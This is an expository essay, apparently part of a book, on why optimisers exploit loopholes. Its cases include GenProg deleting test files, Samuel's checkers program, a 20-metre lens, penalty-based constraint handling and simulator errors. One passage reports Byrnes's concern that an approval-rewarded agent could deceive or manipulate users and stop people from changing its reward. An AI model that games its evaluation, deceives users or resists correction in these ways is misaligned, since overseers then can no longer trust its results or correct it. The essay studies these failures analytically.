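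The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control. The agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond the boundary, including how the reward is calculated, but the calculation has to be outside the agent's control because the calculation defines the task. If the agent could simply declare that it had received a reward, it would have nothing to learn.

Russell and Norvig worried about agents that delude themselves about how well they have done. Sutton and Barto's framework rules out this kind of loophole by definition, because a designer who lets an agent set its own reward has not posed a reinforcement learning problem.

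Defining the reward as outside an agent's arbitrary control does not protect the files used to compute it on a real computer, however. Lehman and colleagues describe a case involving GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. Because of how the experimenters had written the test, that candidate and all the others then received perfect scores. No candidate could set its own score directly, so the score was outside their arbitrary control, as Sutton and Barto's rule would require, but they could still delete the files that the score depended on.

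Someone who blames the designer would say that the experimenters should have protected the files, which is sensible advice. But it is less clear that the measure defined the task in this case, because the candidate changed the measure itself. The experimenters had chosen to compare each output with the correct one, and the deletion left no correct output to compare it with. Sims's towers, by contrast, scored well on a measure that stayed the same.

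### Samuel's constant function

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, found a loophole in his own learning criterion in the 1950s. His checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. It then worked backwards to choose a move, assuming each side would play its best move. The score was a weighted sum of board features. In one version, the program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and adjusted their weights as it played.

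The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it calculated a move later by looking ahead. If the second score was higher, the features that had counted in the program's favour should have had more weight. Samuel reasoned that if the score always matched the result of looking ahead, it would be as good as seeing to the end of the game.

He then pointed out in a footnote that the two scores would also match if they depended only on things that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. A program that gives every position the same score makes no errors by this criterion, but it has no basis for choosing between moves.

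Samuel's remedy was to add a feature, piece advantage, whose weight the program could not alter. It compares the two sides' pieces and values a king at one and a half ordinary pieces. He wrote that including it "prevents" the problem. Sutton and Barto disagree, because the adjustable weights could cancel the fixed one. Suppose the fixed term adds 8 points for every piece the program is ahead, and another feature also rises by one with each piece. If that feature has a weight of −8, the total is constant again. Exact cancellation requires features that together match piece advantage perfectly, and Samuel's list may not have contained any. But even partial cancellation would weaken the term Samuel chose to tie the score to winning.

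Samuel's checkers program sometimes got worse with practice. One copy, Alpha, kept learning while another, Beta, played with fixed weights. When Alpha fell behind in a set number of games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel believed that this freed the search from a local optimum. Sutton and Barto suggest that the reset may instead have removed weights that were consistent with each other but had little to do with winning. The program's recovery is consistent with both explanations, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

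Samuel held the experimenter responsible for the program's goal. He wrote that if someone reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. The experimenter therefore had to set the sign, which was in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". A year later, he defended a broader version of this position in a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

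This is a strong example for the designer's-error view, since Samuel wrote the criterion, saw what was wrong with it and changed it. Yet he always knew that the goal was to win at checkers. He used a substitute because the program could not look far enough ahead to determine who would win, much as Russell and Norvig's designer might weigh the dirt because inspecting the floor is hard.

### Rocks that no geologist would accept

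Unlike winning at checkers, many goals are not defined by rules. *Evolutionary Algorithms as Fitness Function Debuggers* (Mansanne, Carrère and colleagues, 1999) describes an attempt to work out the structure of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions. An evolutionary algorithm generated underground layouts, and its fitness function was a standard criterion in geology based on how the waves line up. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters were delighted when some layouts scored very highly, but an expert then saw that these were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that could not be a solution for "anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

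The polyhedra probably came from the way the algorithm represented the ground. An abstract in *Available papers Chronological order*, a list from the French computer science laboratory LRI, describes related work by some of the same researchers in which the algorithm used Voronoi diagrams. These divide space into cells, each containing everything nearest to one of a set of points. The algorithm can place the points anywhere, including in arrangements that no geological process would produce.

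The abstract of the 1999 paper includes a saying common among practitioners, "If there is a bug in your fitness function, the EA will find it", where EA stands for evolutionary algorithm. But Mansanne and colleagues had not invented the criterion. Geologists had presumably used it, perhaps successfully, to choose between layouts that other geologists thought plausible. The algorithm searched a much larger set, which included absurd layouts that happened to fit the echoes. When a measure is good enough for one search but fails in another, it is hard to say who made the error, or when.

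Lehman and colleagues point out that fitness functions often leave out what experts know implicitly. Experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to exclude them. Marc Schoenauer, one of the researchers on the 1999 paper, later stressed the importance of building in more of this knowledge in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, written with Sebag. One of his examples was underground seismic velocities. Building in such knowledge helps when the experts can state it.

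Sometimes designers can only recognise a good answer when they see one. *What if your inversion has no numerical target?* (Wijns, Boschetti and Kowalczyk, 2003) deals with geological problems that had no established numerical criterion. Instead of applying a formula, an expert judged a series of model outputs by eye, and a genetic algorithm produced the next set. This avoids having to write a measure, but it takes a lot of the expert's time. A run like one of Sims's, with 300 candidates and 100 generations, requires up to 30,000 judgements, which would take more than 83 hours at ten seconds each.

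Samuel also came to think that the designer conveyed expert knowledge poorly. In an unfinished epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that the program had received what experts knew only "as filtered through this programmer". It had been given records of their games but not the reasoning behind their moves, and he now considered this a serious omission.

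### Two jobs for one number

Even a designer who can state the goal may have good reason to give the agent a different reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto made this case in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated the designer's objective, which they called fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. Fitness is a score F(h) for the agent's whole life, h. For each candidate reward function r, they let agents learn from r in a variety of environments and calculated their average fitness. The best reward function is then

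r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the life of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random. The formula doesn't require r* to resemble F.

One of Singh and colleagues' experiments used the food and water task that Booth and colleagues later borrowed. Fitness was the time the agent spent not hungry, and the corners that held food and water could differ between environments. Singh and colleagues tried many settings of the four rewards for hunger and thirst. The best reward functions gave more reward when the agent was not thirsty, as well as when it was not hungry, although thirst did not count towards fitness.

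The extra reward helped because the agent had a limited life in which to learn. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would not need it. A thirsty agent could not eat, so drinking was useful in every environment, and rewarding it guided the agent before it had learned how to stay fed. Barto concludes that rewarding behaviour that is useful across many environments can produce more fitness than rewarding only what fitness measures directly.

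Separating these two jobs complicates the designer's-error view. A designer can state F correctly and deliberately train the agent on a different reward, r. If the agent then drinks all day, it has maximised r but failed at the task. The designer has still made an error about how a particular learner will respond to r, but they can make that error while knowing exactly what they want.

A reward that works with one learner can therefore fail with a better one. A slow learner might benefit from a reward for drinking and go on to eat, while a more capable one might discover that standing by the water earns more reward. Following the advice to reward what you want achieved, not how, avoids this risk but gives up the faster learning that Singh and colleagues found.

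### Learning the reward from experts

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell proposed a way to avoid the difficulty of writing rewards by hand. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best. Ng and Russell still thought of the reward as the most compact and transferable description of a task, so they accepted much of the designer's-error view, but they didn't expect the designer to specify the reward's values.

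The method has a trivial solution similar to Samuel's constant function. It requires the expert's behaviour to earn at least as much as any alternative, and a reward of zero everywhere meets that requirement because all behaviour then earns the same. Ng and Russell therefore favoured simple rewards, and rewards under which departing from the expert's choice would greatly reduce what is earned. Somebody had to choose these preferences, so some of the designer's work remained.

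Pieter Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A good driver balances speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and much else, and would struggle to say how much each is worth. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

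The learner then needs to match only the expert's average totals for each feature. For example, if both spend the same discounted time in each lane and have the same number of collisions, they earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do as well as the expert without discovering what the expert values.

On a simulated highway, the learner picked up several driving styles from short demonstrations, including avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. The method thus reproduces whatever the demonstrator does, good or bad. It also relies on a person to list the features. If the list leaves out pedestrians, a learner can match the expert on every listed feature and still hit a pedestrian. The same kind of omission spoiled the geological criterion, though listing what matters in driving is probably easier than deciding how much each item matters.

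### Which goals a reward can express

Theorists returned to the reward hypothesis in the 2020s. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) proved that Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, cannot express every task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains the two kinds of counterexample.

One kind involves choices that depend on each other. Suppose a hospital robot works in two corridors and may pass people on the left or the right, as long as it uses the same side in both. If "always left" and "always right" both earn the maximum, as we want, then left and right must be equally good choices in each corridor. A robot that keeps left in one corridor and right in the other therefore also earns the maximum, which we wanted to rule out. The designer can solve this by adding the side the robot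 used last to its state. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel's group later showed how to resolve such cases by adding to the state.

The other kind involves situations that never arise. A designer might accept only robots that would behave well in a room they never enter. No reward can distinguish such a robot from one that would behave badly there, since both have the same experiences. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that goals concern only what actually happens. That definition is reasonable, but a designer who might move the robot later has good reason to care how it would behave in the other room.

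Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
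- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better.
- Continuity: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.

The fifth condition is new. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

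u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where u measures how good a history is and t·h is the history h with the step t in front of it. The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The result also covers a designer who sees more than the agent does, provided that the rewards come from what the designer observes.

Some ordinary goals fail the test. Suppose a courier must make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. Plan A is a coin toss between one delivery at one unit over budget and no delivery at one unit under. It averages half a delivery and exactly meets the budget. Plan B is a certain delivery at one unit over budget, which breaks the limit, so A is better. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by a day at home, with no delivery and energy use one unit under budget. Plan A then averages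 a quarter of a delivery and plan B half a delivery, and both stay within the budget, so B is better. This reversal violates independence, so no reward expresses the courier's goal.

The existence of a reward may help little, as dropping the fifth condition shows. If the reward can depend on the entire history, the first four conditions are enough. At each step, the designer gives the agent a reward equal to the amount by which that step raised the value of the history so far. But this requires a function that already gives the right value to every possible history, including ones with piles of polyhedral rock, and a designer who had such a function would have had no loophole.

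The designers of the best-known loopholes cannot use these results as an excuse, because their goals do not appear to break any of the five conditions. Sims got walking creatures with the same velocity score once he let them settle before scoring them. His difficulty was foreseeing that tall creatures would fall over, which he could not have learned from a theorem about which rewards exist.

### Letting users correct the reward

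David Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), proposed changing an agent's reward as users respond to what it does. If a user wanted help getting fitter, a neural network would turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust how the network combined them. The agent would learn mostly from the measurements, so a little feedback could guide a lot of learning. Silver and Sutton argued that people could correct a bad reward gradually. For example, if an agent were making too many paperclips, people could change its reward before it used up the world's resources.

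Under the proposal, a bad reward is still somebody's error, but the designer no longer has to get the reward right in advance. Most practitioners had never done this, since nearly all of the experts Booth and colleagues surveyed designed their rewards by trial and error.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the plan had an unsolved technical problem. An agent that earns reward through its user's approval can get it by deceiving or manipulating the user as well as by being useful. And an agent that can foresee that people are about to change its reward may score higher on its current reward by stopping them.

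How serious this is depends on what the agent can do and how well it can predict people. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the user is part of the environment, so influencing the user is an action like any other. Samuel did not have this difficulty because his program could only make moves on a checkerboard, and he could change its weights whenever he liked.

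## The view that a loophole is a missing constraint

In the mid-2000s, a team at Université Laval in Quebec evolved a four-lens system for a well-known design problem. It met every formal requirement and gave a sharper image than the best designs by human experts, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues describe the problem as underconstrained. The measure didn't need to change, because everyone did want a sharp image, but the problem had no rule about size. People who take this view of loopholes add the missing constraint and apply it to the search.

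Enforcing constraints on a search became a technical subject in the 1980s and 1990s, with its own formulas, test problems and surveys. The resulting methods work well, but only for constraints that someone has already thought of.

### The 20-metre lens

The design problem came from a friendly competition at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. Entrants had to combine four lenses with spherical surfaces, all made of the same ordinary glass, into a system with a focal length of 100 mm. The score was the size of the blurred spot that a point of light makes in the image, averaged over three angles, so lower was better. The rules limited distortion to 1% and required each lens to be at least 2 mm thick, but they set no maximum for any dimension.

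The eleven best entries of 1990 fell into two families of similar designs, and the organisers concluded that these were the best possible. The evolved system belonged to neither family. In *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies*, slides for a 2007 contest, Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues (2007) report that it had a smaller blur spot than the best entry of 1990 (0.00167 mm against 0.00218 mm). They add that the system is "23 meters long!" Its first lens was about 18 metres across. Their written entry for the 2007 contest reports the improvement but not the length.

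The slides give the improvement as 23%, but Lehman and colleagues report a factor of two. They may have confused this lens with another that the same team evolved, which was nearly twice as good as an expert's design.

The team enforced the written constraints carefully. Its program calculated the curvature of the last surface from the other values, so every candidate had the required focal length. It also added 2 mm to the thickness specified by a candidate's genes, so no lens could be too thin. Designs that broke one of the remaining rules, such as the limit on distortion, received scores of around 1,000 or more, while a good legal design scored far below 1. These penalties led the search to designs that obeyed the written rules.

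All five runs of this algorithm converged on the same kind of design, so the giant lens was not a fluke. The team also tried a second algorithm, which used less than a tenth of the computing time. It found a lens of ordinary proportions that belonged to one of the 1990 families and that, unlike the giant lens, somebody might build. However, its blur spot was more than twice as large as the giant lens's.

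Human designers had also used this freedom, but to a lesser extent. The best entry of 1990 contained a lens 231 mm thick, more than twice the focal length of the whole system. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), which presents another solution to the problem, concedes that the solution may not be practical but notes that "the problem did not require it to be so". The experts knew they were solving a puzzle, and they presumably stopped well short of 20 metres because going further did not occur to them.

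### Putting a price on breaking a rule

Evolutionary algorithms have no built-in way to handle constraints. *Constraint-Handling* (2013), a university lecture, calls them "unconstrained search techniques", so designers have to put constraints into the fitness function or into the operations that create new candidates. A candidate is feasible if it satisfies every constraint and infeasible otherwise.

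The most common approach was a penalty function, which makes a candidate's score worse according to how far it breaks a constraint. Kalyanmoy Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, gives the standard form for problems in which a lower score is better:

F(x) = f(x) + R₁v₁(x)² + R₂v₂(x)² + … + Rₘvₘ(x)²

Here f(x) is the original measure, such as the size of the blur spot. Each v is the amount by which candidate x breaks one of the m constraints, and is zero if x satisfies it. The weights R₁ to Rₘ set how heavily each violation is penalised. For the lens, someone could have limited the system's length to half a metre, and v would then have been the excess length.

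The choice of weights matters a great deal, even in a very small problem. Suppose x can be any number from 0 to 10, and we want the smallest x that is at least 5. The answer is obviously 5. If the penalty is 0.5 for each unit by which x falls short, a candidate below 5 scores

x + 0.5(5 − x) = 2.5 + 0.5x

This is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 2.5. The best feasible candidate scores 5, so breaking the rule as badly as possible halves the score. With a weight of exactly 1, every candidate from 0 to 5 scores the same. With any weight above 1, each unit of shortfall adds more to the penalty than it takes off x, and the best score is at x = 5.

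A squared penalty behaves differently. The score below 5 is now x + r(5 − x)², and its lowest point, for any r of at least 0.1, is at

x = 5 − 1/(2r)

With r = 10 the best candidate is 4.95, and with r = 100 it is 4.995. However large r is, the best-scoring candidate breaks the rule slightly, because the penalty for a small enough violation is smaller than the gain from it. An engineer can often ignore this or set the limit a little higher than necessary, but it means that a penalty for breaking a rule does not always make obeying it the best choice.

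### Too light or too heavy

In 1987, Lawrence Davis described a dilemma in setting penalties. If penalties are moderate, the search may settle on infeasible candidates, which break the rules but still score well after the penalty. If penalties are heavy, the search may spend most of its time on infeasible candidates, then find a feasible one and converge on it. Better feasible candidates often descend from infeasible ones, which heavy penalties prevent from reproducing.

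Two years later, Jon Richardson and colleagues published guidelines for choosing penalties. They recommended basing the penalty on how far a candidate is from being feasible, not just on how many constraints it breaks. In the small problem above, x = 0 and x = 4.9 both break one constraint, so a penalty that only counted violations would not steer the search from one towards the other. Richardson and colleagues suggested estimating how much the objective would worsen if the candidate were made feasible, and setting the penalty to about that amount.

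Deb tested the dilemma on a standard engineering problem, finding the cheapest welded beam that can carry a given load. The design has four dimensions and five constraints, including limits on stress and on how far the beam may bend. The best published design cost 2.38. Deb ran a genetic algorithm 50 times with each of several penalty weights, using 80 candidates for 500 generations. With a weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs never found a feasible beam, and only three came within 10% of the best published cost. With larger weights, every run found a feasible beam, but it usually cost over 50% more than necessary.

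Deb explains that under a heavy penalty, the first feasible candidate beats everything else in the population. His selection method always gives the best candidate two copies in the next round. If nothing altered these copies, one feasible beam could fill a population of 80 in seven generations, leaving almost no variety to breed a better one from.

In another of Deb's test problems, a search can score much better by breaking a constraint and taking the penalty. The best feasible score is 13.59 (lower is better), but the best score anywhere is 0. Deb tried a method that David Powell and Michael Skolnick published in 1993, with a penalty weight of 1, and 11 of 50 runs ended without a feasible solution. One of these runs settled on a point that scored 0.42 before the penalty. The point breaks a constraint by about 3.4, so with a penalty of 1 per unit its total is less than 4, far below the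 best feasible score.

A penalty has failed to close a loophole if the search still settles on designs that break the constraint because the gain in the objective outweighs the penalty. A designer can make the penalty heavier to fix this, but the search may then get stuck at the first feasible beam it finds, even if better ones exist.

### Rejecting, repairing and changing the price

The death penalty avoids the need to choose a weight by discarding every infeasible candidate and generating another. *Constraint-Handling* (2010), an earlier version of the lecture, calls this probably the easiest method. It works if feasible candidates are common. In Deb's problem with the best feasible score of 13.59, they make up only about 0.7% of the search space, so a random population of 50 has about a 70% chance of containing none. The program can keep generating candidates until it finds some, but it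 uses no information from the ones it discards. Roboticists called much the same difficulty the bootstrap problem.

A dynamic penalty starts low and rises as the search proceeds. In a method that Jeffrey Joines and Christopher Houck published in 1994, the weight depends on the number of generations so far. If the weight on the squared shortfall in the small problem is half the generation number, t, the best-scoring candidate is at 5 − 1/t, so it moves from 4 in the first generation to 4.99 in the hundredth. The search can explore infeasible candidates early on, and the growing penalty then pushes it toward feasible ones.

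*Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) points out that this method works best when the overall optimum is close to the best feasible solution. If the two are far apart, the low early penalties lead the population in the wrong direction. The 2010 lecture adds that the method is sensitive to its settings and that no guidelines exist for choosing them.

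An adaptive penalty responds to the population instead of following a fixed schedule. For example, the program can raise the penalty's weight when the best candidate has been infeasible for several generations and lower it when the best candidate has been feasible throughout. Rodolphe Le Riche and colleagues instead used a light penalty and a heavy one in the same run. Candidates selected under the light penalty tend to be infeasible and those selected under the heavy one feasible, so the search approaches the boundary of the feasible region from both sides.

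Repair changes infeasible candidates into feasible ones. In the small problem, it could replace any x below 5 with 5. If a program is choosing items to fit in a bag, repair could remove items until the rest fit. The lens program used a closely related method, constructing every candidate to have the right focal length. These methods avoid penalties, but they require the designer to know how to satisfy the constraint as well as how to detect a violation.

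In 1996, Zbigniew Michalewicz and Marc Schoenauer sorted most of the published methods into five categories. According to Deb, these were methods that keep every candidate feasible, penalty functions, methods that treat feasible and infeasible candidates differently, decoders, and hybrids with other kinds of search. A decoder evolves instructions for building a solution and follows them in a way that always gives a feasible result. Michalewicz and Schoenauer found that each method did well on some test problems and badly on others, and recommended the plain penalty with fixed weights. In 2002, a survey by Carlos Coello Coello covered a wider range, including methods modelled on immune systems, human cultures and ant colonies.

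### Deb's three rules

Deb's method, whose journal version appeared in 2000, has no penalty weight at all. It relies on tournament selection, in which the program picks two candidates at random and lets the better one reproduce. Deb decides each tournament by three rules, which he credits to a personal communication from David Goldberg in 1992:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better score on the original measure wins.
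- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

The program never trades a gain in the measure against a violation, because no tournament uses both. Deb argues that this matches engineering practice. A designer who finds that a beam will break has no reason to calculate its cost, because the beam is unusable.

Under this method, no candidate can gain by breaking a constraint, because every feasible candidate beats every infeasible one. In the small problem, x = 5 beats x = 4.999. But the other half of the dilemma remains, because the first feasible candidate still beats everything around it. To preserve variety, Deb let two feasible candidates compete only if they are fairly similar, so different kinds of feasible design can survive together.

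On the welded beam, 28 of 50 runs now came within 1% of the best published cost, with the same number of evaluations as before. With longer runs and random mutations, all 50 came within 0.1%. The genetic algorithm in these runs represented each dimension as a real number. When Deb used binary strings with the same rules, no run came within 50% of the best cost. The rules prevented infeasible beams from winning, but finding a cheap feasible beam also depended on how the algorithm represented and combined designs.

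Deb's rules also make the missing-constraint view easier to distinguish from the view that the designer wrote the wrong measure. When a penalty is part of the score, a missing constraint is a missing term in the formula, so one could equally call the formula wrong. Deb's rules keep the measure and the constraints separate, so an engineer can add a limit on length without changing how the program compares blur spots or deciding how many micrometres of blur a metre of glass is worth.

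Separating the measure from the constraint can affect which goals a designer is able to express. No reward could represent the goal of the courier with an energy budget. That goal is easy to state as a measure and a constraint, although a program would have to check the constraint on the courier's whole plan and not on each day separately.

### Letting some rule-breakers win

Runarsson and Yao thought that always ranking feasible candidates first was too strict, because feasible solutions sometimes lie in separate regions and a search has to pass through infeasible ones to get between them. They analysed when a penalty weight changes the order of two candidates. In the small problem with a squared penalty, x = 6 beats x = 4 only if the weight is above 2. The weight has to be above 10 for 5 to beat 4.9, and above 100 for 5 to beat 4.99. A weight that is high enough to change the order of one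 pair may therefore leave another pair's order unchanged.

The weight affects the result only by changing the order of the candidates, so Runarsson and Yao dropped it and ranked the candidates directly. Their method, stochastic ranking, goes through a list of candidates repeatedly and compares neighbours. If both satisfy all the constraints, the one with the better score on the original measure moves ahead. If at least one violates a constraint, the program compares them by the original measure with probability P and by the size of their violations otherwise. It stops when a complete pass changes nothing or after a set number of passes.

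With P = 0.45, the infeasible 4 beats the feasible 6 in 45% of comparisons. This gives the feasible candidate a small advantage, which repeated passes strengthen. Some infeasible candidates still rank high enough to reproduce, and their offspring may reach a different feasible region.

Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 standard problems, running it 30 times on each. Each generation had 200 candidates, and the best 30 became parents. The runs lasted 1,750 generations on all but one problem. The problems varied widely, and in one of them the feasible region consists of 729 separate small spheres.

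With P = 0.45, all 30 runs found the best known solution on six of the problems, including the one with the spheres, and 20 of the 30 found it on a seventh. Runarsson and Yao also ran the same evolutionary algorithm with Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty instead of stochastic ranking. Stochastic ranking did better on ten of the problems by every statistic they reported. The two methods tied on one problem and had mixed results on the other two. Since only the constraint handling differed, it probably accounts for the difference in results.

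The best value of P lay in a narrow range. Raising P from 0.45 to 0.475 improved many results, but on one problem only six of 30 runs then found any feasible solution. Setting P to 0, which ranks every feasible candidate ahead of every infeasible one, did about as well as 0.45 on seven problems and worse on six. A strict rule like Deb's was therefore often good enough. *Constrained evolutionary optimization*, a later book chapter, argues more generally that choosing a penalty method amounts to choosing a selection rule.

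Even this careful benchmark contained a tiny loophole. Some problems require a quantity to equal an exact value, which a numerical search can hardly achieve, so Runarsson and Yao accepted anything within a very small tolerance. On one such problem, the best (lowest) possible score under the exact rules is 5126.498, but the search reached 5126.497 because of the tolerance. The difference was harmless and Runarsson and Yao explained it, but the constraint they had coded was slightly looser than the one they meant.

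### Programs that are too long or too short

In genetic programming, evolved programs often grow much longer over a run without getting much better, a problem called bloat. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in a 1998 paper, *Fitness Causes Bloat*, that selection produces this growth. There are many more long programs than short ones with any given score, so once improvements become rare, the search drifts towards long programs. Long programs take more time to run and are hard to read, but a fitness function that counts only correct answers does not penalize length.

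On the missing-constraint view, the designer wanted reasonably short programs and forgot to require them. One solution was a hard limit. Koza, for example, limited his programs, which have a branching structure, to 17 levels. Another was parsimony pressure, which subtracts a penalty for length from the score:

score = tests passed − c × length

This penalty can create a new loophole. Suppose there are 20 tests, the shortest correct program has 60 instructions, and a useless program with one instruction passes four tests by luck. If c is 0.3, the correct program scores 20 − 18 = 2 and the useless one scores 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. Because the penalty makes the useless program score higher, a better search would only find it faster.

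A smaller penalty can still cause trouble. If c is 0.1, the correct program scores 14 and the useless one scores 3.9, so the formula ranks them correctly. But early in the run, the most promising program may have 50 instructions and pass six tests, so it scores 1 and loses to the one-instruction program. The population may then fill with useless programs before a correct one can evolve. The search is then stuck, although the designer would see the same useless result.

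Terence Soule and James Foster found in 1998 that the effects of parsimony pressure varied greatly between populations. Some did well under the penalty, while others failed completely and lowered the average. Four years later, Sean Luke and Liviu Panait proposed using length only to break ties, so that a shorter program wins only if it scores as well as a longer one. As with Deb's rules, the designer does not have to choose a weight for trading one goal against another. A one-instruction program that passes four tests can no longer beat a longer one that passes six.

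GenProg, the program-repair algorithm that deleted its target files, also found solutions of this kind. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. The researchers had enforced a constraint, but it limited processor time when they presumably wanted the program to finish.

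Constraints can therefore be wrong in the same way as the original measure. The researchers had to choose a quantity, and the search found programs that had an acceptable value for it but still behaved unacceptably.

### Constraints that nobody has written

A method for handling constraints can enforce only the constraints it is given. If the Laval team had replaced its penalties with Deb's rules or stochastic ranking, the 20-metre lens would still have been feasible and had the smallest blur spot, and a better method might just have found it sooner.

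The field's tests could not reveal this limitation, because every benchmark problem came with a complete list of constraints, and often with a known best solution too. A method did well if it found that solution reliably. This was a sensible way to compare methods, but it did not test whether they could detect a missing constraint. Schoenauer's experience illustrates that handling known constraints and noticing missing ones are different skills. He co-wrote the leading survey of constraint handling in 1996, and three years later he was one of the researchers whose search produced the impossible piles of rock.

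Defenders of the missing-constraint view can reply that each surprise shows which constraint to add next, though this leaves open whether the surprises eventually stop. Nobody had thought to forbid a 20-metre lens, but anyone who saw the drawing could quickly write the rule. Lehman and colleagues similarly write that unacceptable results can prompt discussion that leads to a more explicit understanding of the problem. They also report that in all of the GenProg cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs. The reply is strongest in engineering design, where a person looks at the result before anyone builds it and fixing a missing constraint requires only another run.

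The team's second lens supports part of this reply. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) compares it with a lens that professional designers had produced for a client in about 40 hours. The specification for this camera lens limited the overall length and the diameter of each element, which ruled out a giant lens. The evolved lens met the specification, and its calculated blur spot was about half the size of the professionals'.

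But real lenses are never made perfectly. Thibault and colleagues simulated 20 copies of each design with typical manufacturing errors, such as lenses that were slightly too thick or off-centre. On average, the errors increased the blur of the professionals' lens by 300% and that of the evolved lens by 850%. The evolved lens lost its advantage, with an estimated 90% of copies having a blur spot below 63 micrometres, compared with 32 micrometres for the professionals' lens.

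The specification covered size but did not require the lens to tolerate errors. Thibault and colleagues point out that nothing had guided the search towards robust designs, and they suggest, as the defenders would, making tolerance to errors another objective. This fault was much harder to see than a 20-metre lens, because the evolved lens met every requirement and looked only somewhat unusual. An engineer had to run a separate analysis to discover how fragile it was.

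Thibault and colleagues also explain why such constraints are often missing. Optical designers reject bad shapes as they work, but the shape of a lens is "somewhat difficult to put into numbers" and is more a matter of the designer's personal feeling. Thibault and colleagues do not expect a program to replace human expertise completely.

Recent work on lens design still judges a method partly by how well it finds good solutions within stated limits. *Constrained optimization of a zoom lens with CMA-ES algorithm* (2025) replaces the usual step-by-step improvement of a single design with an evolutionary algorithm, on the grounds that it is more robust. Antonov, Tukker and colleagues, from Leiden University and the chip-equipment maker ASML, also judge a method by whether it finds several good designs. In *Lens-descriptor guided evolutionary algorithm for optimization of complex optical systems*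 (2026), they criticise standard methods for often converging on a single solution and missing others that are about as good, which matter to the engineers who have to choose a design.

Antonov and colleagues first group the possible designs by the direction each surface curves and the material of each lens. Their program then learns which groups are promising. An engineer who receives many good designs can reject those that are too fragile, too expensive or too strange without writing a rule against them in advance. This helps only if the search finds at least one acceptable design and the engineer can recognise what is wrong with the others.

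## The view that a loophole is a fault in the simulator

The 20-metre lens exploited a gap in the rules, but the optics in the Laval team's program were correct, and the lens would in principle have given a sharp image. Researchers who evolved robots and engineering designs in simulation often had a different problem. Their score measured what they wanted and they hadn't forgotten any rule, but some candidates scored well only because the simulated world behaved differently from the real one. People who explained loopholes this way repaired the simulator and kept the score as it was.

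Every simulator has errors, and a person who tests only a few designs may never notice them. Suppose a simulator badly overrates one design in 10,000. An engineer who tries 20 designs has about a 0.2% chance of finding one that is overrated. An evolutionary algorithm that scores 30,000 candidates will produce about three on average, and a single one can take over the population through its descendants because it outscores everything else.

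### Free energy

Sims encountered a simulator fault when he selected creatures for swimming. A simulator moves its world forward in small time steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant until the next step. It worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when a creature moved quickly. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

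A weight swinging on a spring shows where such energy can come from. Let x be the weight's distance from the middle, v its velocity and h the length of a time step. A number ω describes how fast it swings, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. Euler's method calculates

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Each simulated step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω², whereas the energy of a real spring without friction would stay constant. For a slow swing with hω = 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% a step. For a fast one with hω = 0.5, it grows by 25% a step, or more than ninefold in ten steps. Sims's creatures had muscles and water resistance, so the exact figures would differ, but their error also grew with the speed of the motion.

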